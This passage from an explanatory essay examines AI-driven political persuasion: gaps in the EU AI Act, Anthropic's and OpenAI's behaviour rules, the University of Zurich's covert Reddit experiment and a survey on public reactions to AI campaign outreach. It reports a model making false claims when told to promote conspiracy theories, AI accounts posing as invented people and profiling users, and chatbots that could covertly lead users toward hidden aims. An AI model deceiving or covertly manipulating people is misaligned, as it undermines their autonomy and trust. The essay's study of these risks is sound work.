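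There is another gap in politics, where a hidden campaign that shifted millions of voters slightly might cause none of the four kinds of harm to any one of them. The Commission says that those harms can combine with wider harms to society, but gives little guidance on cases where the only harm is to society. Other European laws partly fill this gap. The rules on political advertising require disclosure, and they require explicit consent before an advertiser uses personal data to target someone online. Consumer law has no threshold of significant harm, but it covers businesses dealing with consumers, so it wouldn't obviously apply to a campaign group that sells nothing.

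Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to ensure people know they are dealing with an AI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). All three of Leila's chatbots comply, because the duty doesn't require them to disclose their purpose. The prohibitions added to Article 5 on 2 December 2026 don't address this gap either. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, describes them as bans on systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material.

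### The developers' own rules

AI companies also publish rules for how their models should behave, and these address manipulation that appears honest more directly than the law does. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing, and influencing people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason. It allows emotional appeals only if they are accurate and relevant. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, Anthropic treats that as a sign that something has gone wrong.

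By these standards the one-sided vaccine chatbot fails, and the stepwise one has a problem unless it would be comfortable telling Leila why it asked its questions. On contested political subjects, Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information and usually keep its opinions to itself. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say plainly what it shows, even to people who won't like it. That supports correcting Leila about autism while staying neutral on whether the state should make vaccination compulsory.

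OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which the company revised on 29 October 2026 around five values, including honesty and transparency, and human agency, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) show that an August update had already clarified how models should respond to false or unsupported premises. A request to explain how NASA staged the Moon landings contains such a premise.

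Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reports that a 2025 version of the Model Spec prohibited steering users through selective emphasis or omission of key perspectives, or by pretending to be neutral while secretly pushing an agenda. It also told models not to help with the targeted manipulation of political views, according to the list of rules in thezvi's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

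According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, users and developers could override most of the guidance in the 2025 version of the Spec. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI promises never to use its own hidden instructions to deliberately compromise objectivity in ChatGPT, but that promise doesn't bind a campaign that builds its own chatbot on an OpenAI model. The October 2025 *Model Spec* encouraged but did not require outside developers to follow its principles on customisation, though they still had to comply with OpenAI's usage policies.

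Models also break their developers' rules. In the conspiracy experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 often made false claims when researchers told it to promote a theory, while GPT-5.2 mostly resisted the same instructions.

Companies have started to measure how evenly models treat political issues. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* describes one such test, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% and Claude Opus 4.1 95%. A model could do well on this test and still lead a particular user step by step towards an undisclosed goal. Detecting this would require testing whole conversations in which someone has given the model a reason to hide its aim.

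### The Zurich experiment and consent

University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written replies on the Reddit forum r/changemyview between late 2024 and early 2025. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. Its moderators learned of the experiment only after it ended, and told members in April 2025.

One account posed as a trauma counsellor and another as a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some replies, an AI model inferred the other person's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. The researchers' instructions to the model falsely stated that users had given informed consent. A model can't check a claim like that, so a developer's rules offer little protection against researchers who are willing to lie to it.

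The researchers replied that they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it wasn't harmful. They also said that the study wouldn't have been feasible if they had asked for consent, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. According to the moderators, the university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The researchers later decided not to publish their results.

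The researchers' best defence is that members of this forum had invited others to change their minds. That is more consent to persuasion than the participants in the debunking experiments gave, since they didn't know that anyone would challenge their beliefs. But the forum's members had agreed only to hear from other people, not to take part in research, have an AI model profile them, or weigh the testimony of a counsellor who didn't exist. The debunking participants, by contrast, had joined a study and knew they were talking to an AI. The invented histories are the worst part, because readers on such a forum treat personal experience as evidence.

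Asking for consent would not necessarily have ruined the experiment either. The researchers could have recruited members willing to receive AI replies at some unannounced point over several months, then told them everything at the end. People who sign up may be warier than usual, so the researchers would have had to interpret the results carefully. OpenAI had already tested models on posts from the same forum without replying to anyone, by paying raters to compare the AI's arguments with human ones. That method can't show whether the person who wrote the post would change their mind, but it deceives nobody.

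The AI Act might not have prevented the experiment. Article 5's ban on manipulation took effect only in February 2025, when much of the experiment was over, and significant harm would have been hard to show. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the Act also excludes AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A study that uses a commercial chatbot may not qualify for this exemption, since the company built the underlying model for other purposes. For experiments like this one, ethics committees and the rules of the forum matter more than the ban.

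### How people judge AI political outreach

People dislike being told that someone wants to change their mind, so openness works against the persuader. In February and March 2026, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to name a political or social issue that mattered to them. Participants then read about a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to talk. The researchers randomly varied whether the description said the campaign aimed to inform or to persuade, and whether it said participants would talk with a human campaigner or an AI chatbot.

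The table shows how much each feature changed the average answer on a seven-point scale:

| Answer | Persuading instead of informing (US / UK) | AI instead of a human (US / UK) |
|---|---|---|
| The outreach threatens my freedom to decide | +0.87 / +0.79 | +0.19 / +0.27 |
| The outreach is acceptable | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
| I would avoid campaigns in future | +0.42 / +0.56 | +0.38 / +0.50 |
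| I think worse of the organisation | +0.38 / +0.40 | +0.55 / +0.48 |
| I would take part | −0.18 / −0.23 | +0.02 / −0.03 |

Trying to persuade people raised their sense of threat far more than using AI did, but using AI damaged the organisation's reputation at least as much. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expected the combination to be especially unpopular, but neither effect was stronger when the two were combined. In the UK, using AI made less difference to several answers when the campaign was trying to persuade. In both countries, people who saw AI as risky judged AI outreach more harshly.

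AI had no detectable effect on whether people said they would take part, and the drop for persuasion was clear only in the UK. People may therefore agree to talk to a chatbot that they think a campaign shouldn't use, so a high participation rate wouldn't show that they approve. Participants in the study were reacting to the idea of AI outreach without having a conversation, and some might judge a polite, well-informed chatbot less harshly after using it.

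These penalties give campaigns a reason to hide their aims, or to call persuasion "information". Campaigns can honestly avoid part of the penalties by informing people without trying to persuade them, which worked about as well against conspiracy theories as trying to persuade them. A health service could give its chatbot that instruction, publish it, and truthfully tell parents that the chatbot is there to inform them. The service would also have to stop choosing the chatbot's replies by how many appointments they produce.
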